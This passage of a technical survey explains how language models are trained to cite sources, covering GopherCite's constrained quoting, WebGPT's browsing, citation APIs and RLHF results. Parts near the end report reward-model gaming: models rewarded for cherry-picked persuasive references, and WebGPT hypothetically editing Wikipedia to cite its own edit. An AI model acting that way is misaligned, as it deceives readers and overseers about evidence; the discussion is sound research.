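Evidence-first writing has not become standard. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues have a model produce its answer together with a structured record of each sentence's source, keeping quotation and reasoning separate. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) still compares against ReClaim, but reports diminishing returns from adding document citations to it.

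### Missed evidence and disconnected sentences

Selection errors matter more when the evidence is fixed early. In the three-step method, a later step can ignore an irrelevant span, as Slobodkin and colleagues point out, but no later step adds one that the model missed. For questions, they also prompt the model for only about 100 words of spans. A missed fact can still appear in the answer if the model takes it from the surrounding text, as with Obama's name, but it won't have its own citation. Selection errors matter less in ReClaim because the reference model searches all the passages again before each claim.

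None of the studies measured how often a missed span made an answer worse, but answer coverage gives an indirect indication. ReClaim's two Llama 3 models scored 1.7 points lower than the prompted one-pass version on ASQA, 2.7 lower on ELI5 and 6.2 lower on ExpertQA, where the passages came from ordinary retrieval. Xia and colleagues suggest that the model had a narrower range of material and could no longer fill gaps from memory. Some of the loss is therefore intended, since answer coverage gives credit for expected facts even when no passage supports them. ReClaim is also weaker when an answer has to combine several sources, which its training did not specifically address. Copying the references more than doubles the length of the output.

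Sentences written one group at a time can read as if each began a new answer. To test this, Slobodkin and colleagues kept the same plans but hid the earlier sentences from the model. In an answer about the Ohio River, the second sentence introduced the river again and repeated its length. When the model could see the earlier text, it began the sentence with "The river flows" and went on to give the direction. Of 113 sentences, about 30% were more cohesive when the model could see the preceding ones, mostly because it referred back to people and things more naturally. Raters gave the merged version with that context 4.9 out of 5 for fluency on both tasks, no lower than the scores for answers from ALCE's prompt.

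In ReClaim, only the trained claim model could use its earlier claims to write fluently and still keep to the new reference. Giving the untrained model its own earlier claims along with the new reference left fluency at 29.4 on ASQA and cut citation recall from 94.5% to 70.5%.

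## Making quotations exact

A quotation is quick to check, but a model copying one from a document can get the words wrong, as the prompted version of ReClaim often did. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* gives an example in which the model quoted a sentence about schools but changed "culturally responsible learning environments" to "culturally responsive learning environments". That change does little harm, but a wrong number or a missing "not" would look just as convincing.

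Training can make exact copying more common, as *Verifiable by Design* does for quotations from memory, but only software can guarantee that a quotation is exact. The software can restrict the model to words that continue a real passage, search the source for a finished quotation, or copy the text from a location the model gives.

### Restricting the next token

Under *constrained decoding*, the model can choose only tokens that keep its output valid. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, used this method in GopherCite, a question-answering system that DeepMind built on its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. GopherCite writes a claim, the title of a document and a quotation as a single string:

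`%<Claim>%(Document title)%[Quote from document]%`

The claim comes before its evidence, the reverse of the order in ReClaim. A developer can therefore also supply a finished claim and have the model write only the evidence for it. The marks between the parts tell the software which rule applies:

| What the model has just written | What it may write next |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet, or `%<` (start of a claim) | Any token |
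| `>%` (end of the claim) | The mark that opens a title |
| `%(` (start of a title) | The exact title of a document in the prompt |
| `)%` (end of the title) | The mark that opens a quotation |
| `%[` (start of a quotation) | Tokens that begin or continue a quotation from the documents, or the mark that ends it |
| `]%` (end of the quotation) | Any token, including the start of another claim |

To enforce a rule, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero before it draws the next one. Let *q* be the quotation so far. The allowed set *A*(*q*) contains every token *t* for which *q* followed by *t* occurs in the documents, plus the closing mark. If the model gives token *t* the probability p(*t*), the software draws from

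p′(*t*) = p(*t*) / (sum of p(*u*) over all *u* in *A*(*q*)) if *t* is in *A*(*q*), and 0 otherwise.

The four passages in the earlier prompt about the Brooklyn Bridge show how quickly the allowed set shrinks. Suppose that each word or punctuation mark is one token and that the model is quoting evidence for the year when work began:

| Quotation so far | Allowed next, besides the closing mark | Where the passages have it |
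|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Any of 45 different words and punctuation marks | Anywhere |
| the | bridge, Brooklyn, engineers | "on the bridge", "designed the Brooklyn Bridge", "to the engineers at the bridge" |
| the bridge | began, full stop | "the bridge began", "at the bridge." |
| the bridge began | in | "began in January" |
| the bridge began in | January | "in January 1870" |
| the bridge began in January | 1870 | "January 1870" |

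Without the restriction, Gopher would choose from 32,000 tokens at every step. The software has to match the whole quotation so far, not just the last word or two. A looser check would let the model write "the bridge began in 1909", because "in 1909" also occurs in the passages, as the year the Manhattan Bridge opened.

GopherCite's rule leaves some room for this kind of error. It accepts text from any document in the prompt, including one whose title the model did not give, although GopherCite usually saw only one document at a time when answering. It also allows a new quotation to begin inside the same brackets, and the demonstrations that Menick and colleagues wrote for Gopher join separate fragments with an ellipsis. With the four bridge passages, "the bridge ... opened in 1909" would consist entirely of exact quotations but give the wrong year for the Brooklyn Bridge. The researchers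 describe their code as a prototype. During training, they also penalised outputs with malformed quotations, wrong titles or text that did not match the source.

Models can learn to quote accurately without constrained decoding. Prompted with a few demonstrations, Gopher chose decent evidence but had trouble reproducing it word for word, especially when the quotation was long. After only 60 steps of fine-tuning on answers that human raters had approved, it quoted perfectly about 75% of the time without constrained decoding.

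Constrained decoding removes invalid tokens, but the remaining ones may be unsuitable. If the model gives nearly all its probability to a forbidden token, the formula shares that probability among the remaining tokens, however unlikely they were. After "the bridge", a model about to write "opened" has to write "began", end the sentence or stop quoting. The text about schools presents a similar problem, because the phrase "culturally responsive learning environments" also appears in what looks like a heading, just before a student's remark. GopherCite's rule would accept the phrase and then force the model either to quote the student or to stop.

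### Searching for a finished quotation

Software can instead let the model write freely and then look for its quotation in the source. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues did this in *WebGPT* with a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that they trained to use a text-based web browser. The model browses with commands such as "Search" and "Scrolled down". To save evidence, it writes "Quote:" followed by the quotation. If the current page contains those words, the software saves them with the page's title and domain name. Otherwise, it adds no reference.

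When browsing ends, the model writes its answer seeing only the question and the saved references, so a misquotation never reaches the writing step. A failed command presumably still counts toward the action limit (100 in the main tests), but the model can try again.

Searching for the quotation requires only the model's output, so it works with any model. Constrained decoding requires control over how the model selects tokens, which many commercial services don't give their customers. But an exact search can reject a quotation over a trivial difference. Menick and colleagues ignored capitalization when they checked quotations during training, presumably for this reason.

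FullCite, the 2026 framework behind the example about schools, tolerates larger differences. Its prompt requires the model to follow every claim with a document's identifier and an exact quotation. In the version with *approximate matching*, software compares the quotation with the cited document and replaces it with the most similar real text. It measures similarity by the words that the two texts share:

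J(*A*, *B*) = (number of different words in both *A* and *B*) / (number of different words in either)

This ratio, called Jaccard similarity, must reach 0.7. The misquoted sentence about schools and the original have 13 words in common out of 15, which gives 0.87, so the software restores "responsible". The reader then sees a real quotation, though it may no longer support the claim. Leaving out a "not" would hardly lower the score, so the restored sentence could contradict the claim it follows.

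FullCite's researchers compared this version with plain prompting and with constrained decoding, using two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They scored how well the cited spans matched reference spans in the documents. Each cell gives the score for Qwen and then for Gemma, on a scale of 0 to 100. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions:

| Method | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
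| Prompt only | 12.8 / 12.4 | 6.2 / 28.8 | 5.6 / 16.0 |
| Approximate matching | 61.9 / 41.8 | 24.2 / 20.9 | 28.4 / 30.1 |
| Constrained decoding | 55.1 / 30.0 | 17.4 / 20.8 | 27.2 / 27.3 |

Approximate matching beat constrained decoding in all six comparisons, sometimes only slightly. Both methods beat plain prompting except with Gemma on BioASQ. Like gold-citation coverage, the score gives little credit for good evidence that differs from the reference.

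The stricter methods also answered fewer questions. When an output is invalid, FullCite regenerates the whole answer up to three times, sampling tokens more randomly each time. If every attempt fails, it replies that it can't answer from the documents. On ASQA, this happened for 41.7% of questions with approximate matching and 56.6% with constrained decoding, compared with 0.2% for plain prompting. Some refusals may be correct, since a document can lack an explicit statement to quote, but the researchers had already removed about 350 ASQA questions for that reason.

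Enforcing the format made the models cite documents when they would otherwise have answered only yes or no. On BioASQ's yes/no questions, the citation rate rose from 35.6% with plain prompting to more than 90% with either of the other methods. But with all three methods, more than 80% of citations still went to the first two of the five documents BioASQ supplies per question.

### Pointing to the text instead of copying it

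Instead of having a model write out a quotation, the developer can number the sentences in a document, have the model give the number of the sentence it relies on, and let software copy that sentence into the answer. This guarantees that the quotation matches the document. Matt Yeung calls this kind of guarantee *Deterministic Quoting*. The software developer Simon Willison says that building it takes careful prompting and complex code. Developers can also train a model to write sentence numbers, as with the research system LongCite.

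With pointers, a valid number guarantees an exact quotation, but as with passage labels, it can be the wrong number. Software can catch a copying error more easily than a wrong number, because the miscopied words usually don't occur in the source.

Anthropic's *Citations* describes an interface in which Claude models point to the passages they cite. Software splits each plain-text or PDF document into sentences, and the model can cite one sentence or several in a row. The model writes its citations in a compact standard format, which the software turns into a location and the quoted text.

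In Anthropic's example, a document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The model's claim that the grass is green comes with a citation to characters 0 to 20 of document 0. Counting starts at 0 and the end position is not included, so the software copies the first 20 characters, which are the first sentence and the space after it. PDF citations give page numbers instead of character positions. Developers who want larger or smaller units can divide a document into their own blocks, and the citations then give block numbers. The interface can't cite images, so a scanned PDF without extractable text can't be used as evidence.

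An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Citations* guaranteed "valid pointers to the provided documents", because the software extracts the quoted text. Anthropic likewise promises in its sample code that the feature won't cite documents or locations that the user did not provide. Neither promise covers whether the cited sentence supports the claim, and some claims may get no citation. Anthropic recommends that developers who extract data from documents check that each value has at least one citation, since the interface doesn't guarantee it. The company also reports that citations were better than with prompting in its own tests, but it gives no figures in the documentation. The quoted text doesn't count towards the output tokens that customers pay for.

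OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* is a guide for developers who want to build something similar. The developer gives each source an identifier and may number its lines. The model then writes a marker with the identifier and, if the developer wants, a range of lines. Software converts the marker into a link or a highlighted passage. The guide recommends citing blocks of text in most cases, because line ranges are more precise but harder for the model.

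OpenAI's suggested prompt tells the model not to invent identifiers or line ranges, but the model may still do so. The sample code for reading the markers checks that an identifier has the right form, but not that it belongs to a real source. To guarantee that a citation points to real text, a developer has to add that check and another that the cited lines exist.

OpenAI also offers ready-made search tools. A citation from its web search contains the page's address and title, with start and end positions in the model's answer, whereas Anthropic's positions refer to the source. A developer can use OpenAI's positions to place a link beside the right words, but the reader still has to find the supporting passage on the page.

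For uploaded files, OpenAI's citations give the file's name, its identifier and the citation's position in the answer. According to OpenAI's *File search*, the tool doesn't return the retrieved text by default, but developers can request it. The sample code in Google's *File Search*, for Gemini models, similarly prints a file name and a source for each citation. An accurate file name tells the reader where to look but doesn't quote the passage.

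### Exact words, wrong evidence

Exact quotations can still be poor evidence, as Menick and colleagues found when they tested Gopher before any fine-tuning. They gave it a few worked demonstrations and 121 questions from ELI5. In one version, it wrote a claim followed by a constrained quotation. In the other, it wrote only the claim, and software chose the stretch of sentences in the document closest in wording to the claim. Human raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the evidence convinced them that the whole answer was true.

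Answers with constrained quotations met both conditions for 20.7% of questions, and answers with matched evidence for 42.1%. The text was exact in both versions, so exactness can't explain the difference. The matched version had other advantages, since its evidence was always two sentences longer than the answer and the software chose among eight answers based on different search results. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of choosing evidence by similarity, but it does show that an exact quotation can fail to support an answer.

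FullCite made a similar comparison four years later, with mixed results. Gemma wrote an answer first, and software then retrieved supporting sentences. On ASQA, this method scored 75.1 for matching the reference spans, compared with 30.0 for Gemma with constrained decoding. It also scored higher on ExpertQA (32.7 to 27.3) but lower on BioASQ (16.8 to 20.8). ASQA is an easy case for retrieval because each question came with fewer than two documents on average.

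Training on human feedback later greatly improved GopherCite's choice of quotations, but it still made errors that no check for exactness could catch. Asked for the date when the pubs ran dry in a poem called "9-3", GopherCite gave a date in March 1977 and quoted the poem accurately, but the quoted lines contain no date. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it answered that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a web page that said so in nearly the same words. Raters agreed that the quotation supported the claim but rejected the claim as a reply because it doesn't explain why the seeds are on the outside.

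### What a short quotation cannot establish

Some claims are hard to support by quotation even when the documents contain all the necessary information. Menick and colleagues give the example of the negative claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Unless a source states this, the evidence would have to list the occupations of every president. Statistical claims have the same problem. Anyone with a copy of Wikipedia could count how many articles on plants contain the word "foam", but no sentence in Wikipedia gives the total.

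Other claims depend on several sources. The claim that Washington Roebling fell ill about two years after work on the bridge began needs two passages, one for the year he fell ill and one for the year work began. GopherCite could attach only one quotation to an answer, but a system that allows more could quote both. Longer chains of reasoning also need an argument for why the claim follows from the quotations.

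People also rarely write down what everyone knows. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. It would have been hard to find a page stating that the drink doesn't make wings grow. The method works better when someone has published a correction. GopherCite correctly answered that people use all of their brain, because it could quote an article debunking the myth that they use only 10% of it.

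The Red Bull question comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both true and informative. Without sources, Gopher's answers were true and informative 21.2% of the time. Many of the false answers cited real quotations from metaphorical, satirical or fictional sources. One answer about what firemen do to houses with controversial books came from the plot of *Fahrenheit 451*.

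A quotation can also mislead by omission. A model might quote one study and leave out several that failed to replicate it, or present one side of a dispute as settled. GopherCite's human raters saw the quotation and the document's title, and the reward model trained on their judgements received only the quotation from the document. Training could therefore do little to discourage quotations that the surrounding text contradicted.

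Nakano and colleagues note that their procedure rewards references that human judges find convincing, whether or not they fairly represent the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept the assumptions in a question. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Citations also make an answer look more authoritative, so readers may rely on it too much.

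As a remedy, both groups suggest *debate*, in which a second model looks for evidence against the claim. It could answer a selective quotation by quoting the failed replications. A negative claim would stand if the second model couldn't find a counterexample, such as one president who did research on AI. The first model then wouldn't have to list every president, but the result would be only as reliable as the second model's search. Neither group tested the idea. Menick and colleagues also suggest letting a model argue from common sense where there is nothing to quote, as with Red Bull. They doubt that a list of approved sources would be enough, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every subject. They expect even debate to be too weak for statistical claims.

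## Training with human feedback to browse and quote

Software can guarantee that a quotation is exact, but someone still has to judge whether it supports the claim. In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI, Google and DeepMind paid people to make such judgements and trained models on them. WebGPT and GopherCite relied on *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

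### WebGPT's browser and its human teachers

WebGPT's browser shows web pages as plain text. At each step, the model receives a summary with the question, the quotations saved so far, its past actions, part of the current page and the number of actions left. This summary is its only memory of earlier steps. It replies with one command:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search, with a query | Sends the query to Microsoft's search engine Bing and shows the results |
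| Clicked on link, with a number | Opens that link |
| Find in page, with some text | Jumps to the next place where the text occurs |
| Quote, with some text | Saves the text as a reference if it occurs on the page |
| Scrolled down or Scrolled up, with a number from 1 to 3 | Moves through the page |
| Top, Back | Returns to the top of the page, or to the previous page |
| End: Answer | Stops browsing and starts the answer |
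| End: Nonsense or Controversial | Stops without answering |

Nakano and colleagues show a browsing session about how to train local crows to bring gifts. The first four actions are a search, a click on a page called "Gifts From Crows", a quotation and a return to the search results. The summary then contains one saved quotation and shows that 96 actions remain.

GPT-3 had never seen these commands, so people had to demonstrate them. Contractors used a graphical version of the browser to answer 6,209 questions, 92% of them from ELI5. They also compared 21,548 pairs of answers, most of them written by models. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, so the dataset took roughly 5,100 hours to produce. Five of the 56 contractors supplied about half the data.

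To compare two answers, a contractor read each in turn with its references, rated how trustworthy the sources were, and marked how well each claim was supported, then chose between the answers. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Contractors did not have to research the facts themselves, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be difficult and subjective. The instructions gave the most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information, ahead of whether it answered the main question.

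Training used none of this detail except the final choice in each comparison. For most of the project, contractors could skip the rest in 90% of comparisons. The reward model therefore had to learn from overall preferences that unsupported claims were bad. Those preferences were noisy, since two contractors agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

### Imitation, reinforcement learning and best-of-64

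OpenAI's researchers used the data in four ways:

1. *Imitation.* They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations, so that it learned to issue the commands a person would issue and to write a similar answer.
2. *Reward model.* They trained a copy of the imitation model to read a question and an answer with its references, and to output a score.
3. *Reinforcement learning.* The imitation model browsed and answered new questions. Its reward was the score of the finished answer, minus a penalty for drifting away from its original behaviour.
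4. *Best-of-n.* The imitation model answered the same question 4, 16 or 64 times, and the software kept the answer with the highest score.

The difference between two scores gives the predicted preference. If answers *A* and *B* have scores r(*A*) and r(*B*), the probability that a person prefers *A* is

P(*A* preferred to *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(*A*) − r(*B*)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

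The largest model had 175 billion parameters. These are its results on ELI5:

| Answers compared | How often people preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Best-of-64 and human demonstrators | 56% |
| Best-of-64 and the top-voted Reddit answer | 69% |
| Best-of-64 and imitation alone | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning and imitation alone | 58% |

A model that only imitates people should be preferred to them at most 50% of the time, unless it makes fewer careless mistakes. The system was preferred to its demonstrators 56% of the time, which suggests that it learned something from the comparisons that it could not have learned from the demonstrations.

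The 69% preference over Reddit is less informative about citation because contractors compared only the text of the answers. Reddit answers rarely have references, so the researchers removed WebGPT's and hired new contractors who had not seen the detailed instructions. Many ELI5 questions had also received only a few hasty replies.

By this formula, the 68% preference gained from extra samples corresponds to a lead of about 0.75 points, while doubling the number of demonstrations raised the model's score by only about 0.13. But extra samples take a lot of computing because each is a complete browsing session of up to 100 actions. Nakano and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of computing, some sampling was efficient but too much was wasteful, and that smaller models should draw fewer samples. They settled on 4 for their model with 760 million parameters and 16 for the one with 13 billion.

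None of these results shows how often the references supported the claims. The preferences also reflect how coherent and useful an answer was, so a clear answer could win despite a weak citation.

### GopherCite's training loop

GopherCite's researchers measured support directly. They also left out the browsing. The software sends the user's question to Google unchanged, and the model only has to read the results, answer and quote. The training followed a loop:

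1. *Write candidates.* Gopher, prompted with a few worked examples, wrote tens of thousands of answers with evidence. This replaced the human demonstrations, which are expensive to collect.
2. *Keep the good ones.* Raters marked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether its evidence supported it. The researchers fine-tuned Gopher on about 5,000 answers that passed both tests.
3. *Train a reward model.* Raters also chose the better of two answers to the same question, and a model with 7 billion parameters learned to predict their choices.
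4. *Optimise.* The researchers used the reward model for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n.
5. *Repeat.* Raters judged the improved model's answers, which went into the next round of training.

The researchers ran this loop four times on datasets with short factual answers and twice more on ELI5. They took training data only from raters who had agreed with the researchers' judgements at least 85% of the time on a trial set. In the first trial, 24 of 100 people qualified, and the pool eventually reached 113.

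The reward model was trained on 33,242 pairs of answers, of which people had rated 27,425. Software built the other 5,817 from FEVER, a dataset of claims that human annotators had labelled as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. For example, Gopher turned the claim that Roman Atwood is a content creator into the question "Who is Roman Atwood?", and the software paired the original claim with its negation, using the same quotation for both. In other pairs, both answers made the same claim, but one had random sentences in place of the real quotation. The reward model must use the evidence to choose correctly between those two answers. When Menick and colleagues rated 50 of the automatic pairs themselves, they agreed with 87% of the labels.

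The researchers gave the reward model only the quoted part of the document, so that it had the same information as the raters. They also trained it on a second task, predicting whether raters would find an answer both supported and plausible.

During reinforcement learning, a model can discover one kind of answer that scores well and then produce little else. To prevent this, the training minimised a weighted sum of two quantities:

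loss = α · KL + (1 − α) · *L*

Here *L* is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as the expected reward rises. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned model it started as. A larger α keeps the model closer to its starting point but allows less improvement in reward. The researchers tried α values of 0.05 and 0.1, and chose 0.1.

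When GopherCite answers a question, it retrieves up to ten pages and draws up to 64 answers, each from a single page. The user sees the one with the highest reward. In the table, each figure is the percentage of questions with an answer that raters found both supported and plausible:

| Method | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, one answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
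| Fine-tuned model, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of n | 74.8 (n = 64) | 66.9 (n = 16) |
| The dataset's own answers and evidence | 83.5 | none available |

The tests used only 115 questions from Natural Questions and 121 from ELI5, with 90% margins of error between 6 and 8 points. The last row shows results for answers that annotators had paired with a Wikipedia paragraph. Raters still rejected about one in six of these pairs, so GopherCite's 80% is close to what human-chosen evidence achieved.

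Raters preferred GopherCite's answers over the dataset's own 49.5% of the time on Natural Questions, and over the top Reddit answers 42.9% of the time on ELI5. The ELI5 result doesn't show that GopherCite is worse than WebGPT, because Menick and colleagues kept only Reddit answers that linked to a source, which tend to be better than average. Their raters also often judged answers more by structure than by content.

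### Why best-of-n often did better than reinforcement learning

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning optimize the same score, but with reinforcement learning users don't have to wait for dozens of answers. Best-of-n still brought larger gains over a single answer from the fine-tuned model. It added about 30 points on Natural Questions and about 21 on ELI5, while reinforcement learning added about 10 on each.

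Reinforcement learning did not always combine well with choosing the best of many sampled answers. For WebGPT, it added little once the system was choosing among many answers. For GopherCite, it lowered the best-of-64 result on Natural Questions by 5 points, though this is within the margin of error, and improved results on ELI5 at every number of samples tested.

Part of the explanation is that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less diverse. The model concentrates on the kinds of answer that have scored well, even with a penalty for drift, so choosing the best of sixty-four answers improves the result less. GopherCite's reinforcement learning also used four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions, which may be why it helped on ELI5 but not on Natural Questions.

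Nakano and colleagues suggest further reasons that apply to browsing. A model can't predict which links will lead to good pages. With 64 attempts, it can visit many more sites, and the software then chooses among the attempts based on what each one found. Their reward model was also trained mainly on answers from imitation and best-of-n models, so its scores may have been less reliable for the unfamiliar answers that reinforcement learning produces. Finally, reinforcement learning requires tuning many settings, which best-of-n almost entirely avoids.

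More samples can also make answers worse in some respects. On ELI5, the share of plausible answers from GopherCite's reinforcement-learning model fell as the number of samples rose. A larger set of samples is more likely to include a good answer, but also one that the reward model overrates.

### Declining the weakest questions

The system can also use the reward score to determine when not to answer. GopherCite compares the score of its best answer with a fixed threshold and replies "I don't know" if the score is too low. A developer can change the threshold without retraining the model.

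With a threshold that made GopherCite decline about 30% of questions, the share of its answers that were supported and plausible rose from 80% to 90% on Natural Questions and from 67% to 80% on ELI5. These rounded figures imply the following results for every 100 questions:

| Setting | Good answers | Poor answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, answer everything | 80 | 20 | 0 |
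| Natural Questions, decline 30 | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| ELI5, answer everything | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| ELI5, decline 30 | 56 | 14 | 30 |

By declining to answer some questions, GopherCite lost 17 good answers and removed 13 poor ones on Natural Questions. The tradeoff was better on ELI5, where it lost 11 good answers and removed 19 poor ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a poor answer does. A reader who trusts an unsupported medical claim could be harmed far more than one who has to look elsewhere.

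Menick and colleagues also tried using the probability that the language model assigned to its own answer, on the theory that low-probability answers are less likely to be right. The reward score worked better on both datasets. But the reward model predicts whether raters will approve of an answer and its quotation, so it is poorly suited to detecting a false answer with convincing evidence.

### Supported but false

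The main objection to this approach is that it allows errors like the "wings" answer about Red Bull. The clearest evidence is from TruthfulQA, where GopherCite scored 59.3% for support and plausibility but 22.2% for truth and informativeness.

The two scores came from separate evaluations of the same answers. Raters saw each answer with its quotation when judging whether it was supported. To judge whether it was true, they saw it without the quotation, alongside the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers. An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false, so "I don't know" was true but not informative.

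| System | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher, without sources | 31.0% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite, best of 16 | 22.4% | 22.2% |
| WebGPT, best of 64 | 75% | 54% |

Gopher scored higher for truth because about 10% of its answers were true but gave no information. GopherCite almost never gave such an answer, because its training pushed it to answer every question directly. Teaching it to quote evidence left the share of answers that were both true and informative practically unchanged.

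The rating instructions probably contributed. Raters were to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false, but also to assume for the task that Wikipedia is always correct. The instructions didn't cover slogans, jokes or fiction. Raters' comments suggest that many knew the answers weren't literally true. The raters did reject some satire, including a claim that a missing line on your palm means "you are a heartless pig". Menick and colleagues think that more attention to such cases, including questions written to provoke them, could narrow the gap.

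WebGPT did much better, but the table doesn't allow a fair comparison with GopherCite. People judged WebGPT's answers too, but the researchers first cut them to 50 tokens and removed any incomplete final sentence. This accidentally left about 3% of the answers empty, and these counted as true but uninformative. The systems also had different base models and search engines, and WebGPT wrote paragraphs, which leave more room for qualifications than GopherCite's short claims.

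Some of the difference may still be real. WebGPT's contractors had instructions to prefer trustworthy sources, and Nakano and colleagues credit these instructions, along with Bing's filtering, for WebGPT's improvement over GPT-3. Every WebGPT model gave answers that were both true and informative more often than any GPT-3 model they tested. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck under one prompt and that it had no comment under another. WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself and that people might be angry.

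It still sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources on TruthfulQA. The researchers suspect this happened because the questions were unlike the ELI5 questions in its training data, and they suggest adding deliberately misleading questions to that data.

### References chosen to persuade

Nakano and colleagues asked the model for references mainly to improve the human feedback. Judging whether a source backs a claim is easier than judging whether the claim is true, and clear instructions for the task are easier to write, so raters should agree more often. But raters judge the model on sources it chose itself, which rewards the model for cherry-picking. The researchers expect this problem to grow with more capable models and more subjective questions.

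The researchers tested a related weakness by asking about 20 conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, each in a sceptical, neutral and affirming way. For the moon landing, the sceptical question was whether it could really be fake, and the affirming one was why the government had faked it. Affirming questions seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often, though the researchers call this only suggestive because there were just 60 questions. Overall, the models rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the wording of the questions had no clear effect on this tendency. The experiment can't show whether the inaccurate answers came from selective quotation or from searches that led to bad pages.

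A model with more freedom on the web could create its own evidence. Nakano and colleagues point out that if WebGPT could fill in forms, it might edit a Wikipedia article and then cite it. Reinforcement learning would reward this if the model happened to try it, even though no person had demonstrated it. WebGPT cannot do this because its browser can only send searches to Bing and follow existing links.

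### Citing in conversation

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google chatbot with up to 137 billion parameters. Crowdworkers read its replies, looked up any claims that needed checking, and rewrote the replies to include the web addresses of their sources. LaMDA learned to do the same with its own drafts from about 40,000 annotated turns of conversation.

In one example, a user asks about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. LaMDA's draft includes the claim that she inspired Joan Miró, which is very unlikely because he was active until the late 1960s and her first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s. LaMDA searches for both names and finds nothing to support the claim. Its final reply instead mentions that Gascoigne practised Japanese flower arrangement, and gives the address of a page from Australia's National Gallery.

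LaMDA's replies that contained claims about the world were attributable to known sources 73.2% of the time. The paper also reports a "citation accuracy" of 65%, which measures how often replies that needed a source included a URL, not whether the page supported the reply. LaMDA didn't quote its sources, so readers had to find the relevant passage themselves.

DeepMind's Sparrow is closer to GopherCite. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained it from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using human preferences and 23 rules of conduct. Raters chose among four replies to each message, two with evidence from a Google search and two without. Their choices trained the reward model to judge which evidence was good and when evidence was useful, as it is for a question about the radius of the Earth but not for "How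 are you?"

The best version of Sparrow writes four replies without evidence and four with it, then shows the one with the highest combined score for preference and rule-following. The evidence is a fragment of up to 500 characters around the snippet that Google returned, so Sparrow doesn't select its own quotation. When Sparrow gave evidence on factual turns, raters found 78% of its replies supported and plausible. The prompted model scored 61% when it had to search every time and 70% when it could choose whether to search. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n worked well together for Sparrow, unlike for WebGPT.

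Evidence did not always make Sparrow safer. People could still easily provoke it into giving medical advice or repeating stereotypes, both of which its rules forbade. Glaese and colleagues suspect this is partly because it often found convincing web pages, including forum posts, to support such replies.

### From human raters to automated rubrics

Much like WebGPT, today's search agents search, open pages and collect evidence over many steps. Their training rewards increasingly come from software instead of people, because automated judgements are cheaper and can cover far more answers. A simple automated reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so an agent can earn full reward for a lucky guess or for a correct answer with irrelevant citations.

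*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) replaces this with a checklist. It uses artificial questions that require several connected facts, and breaks each question into simple statements about people or things that the agent has to identify. Suppose the question is who took over as chief engineer of the bridge that opened on 24 May 1883. One statement is that the unnamed bridge opened on that date, and the other is that the unnamed person took over as its chief engineer. To earn full reward, the agent has to name the Brooklyn Bridge and Washington Roebling, cite web pages that support both statements, and connect the statements in a chain that leads to the answer.

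This rewards support for each step, which the overall preferences used to train WebGPT could not do. But the checklist comes from how the question was constructed, and an ordinary "why" question has no such list.

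## Building training data for citation without human annotators

A model could learn to cite by imitation if it had enough examples, each with a question, some passages, and an answer that links every sentence to the passage supporting it. Ordinary text rarely contains such links. Most web pages give no sources, and a footnote often points to a whole book or article without showing which part supports the claim. People can add the links by hand, but WebGPT's dataset took roughly 5,100 hours of their work. Researchers have therefore used language models to write the examples and software to decide which to keep.

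### Copying a stronger model

The simplest recipe is *distillation*, in which a weaker model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, had ChatGPT write cited answers to about 3,000 questions, spread evenly over ALCE's three datasets. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on these answers. Each cell gives citation recall, citation precision and answer coverage, in per cent:

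| Model | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, prompted | 14.1 / 15.3 / 34.2 | 7.5 / 7.7 / 8.2 | 14.4 / 8.9 / 7.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, distilled | 74.8 / 68.0 / 35.6 | 18.7 / 18.9 / 17.3 | 49.7 / 45.7 / 12.0 |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 74.7 / 71.0 / 40.0 | 17.7 / 20.6 / 18.3 | 50.9 / 47.6 / 13.5 |

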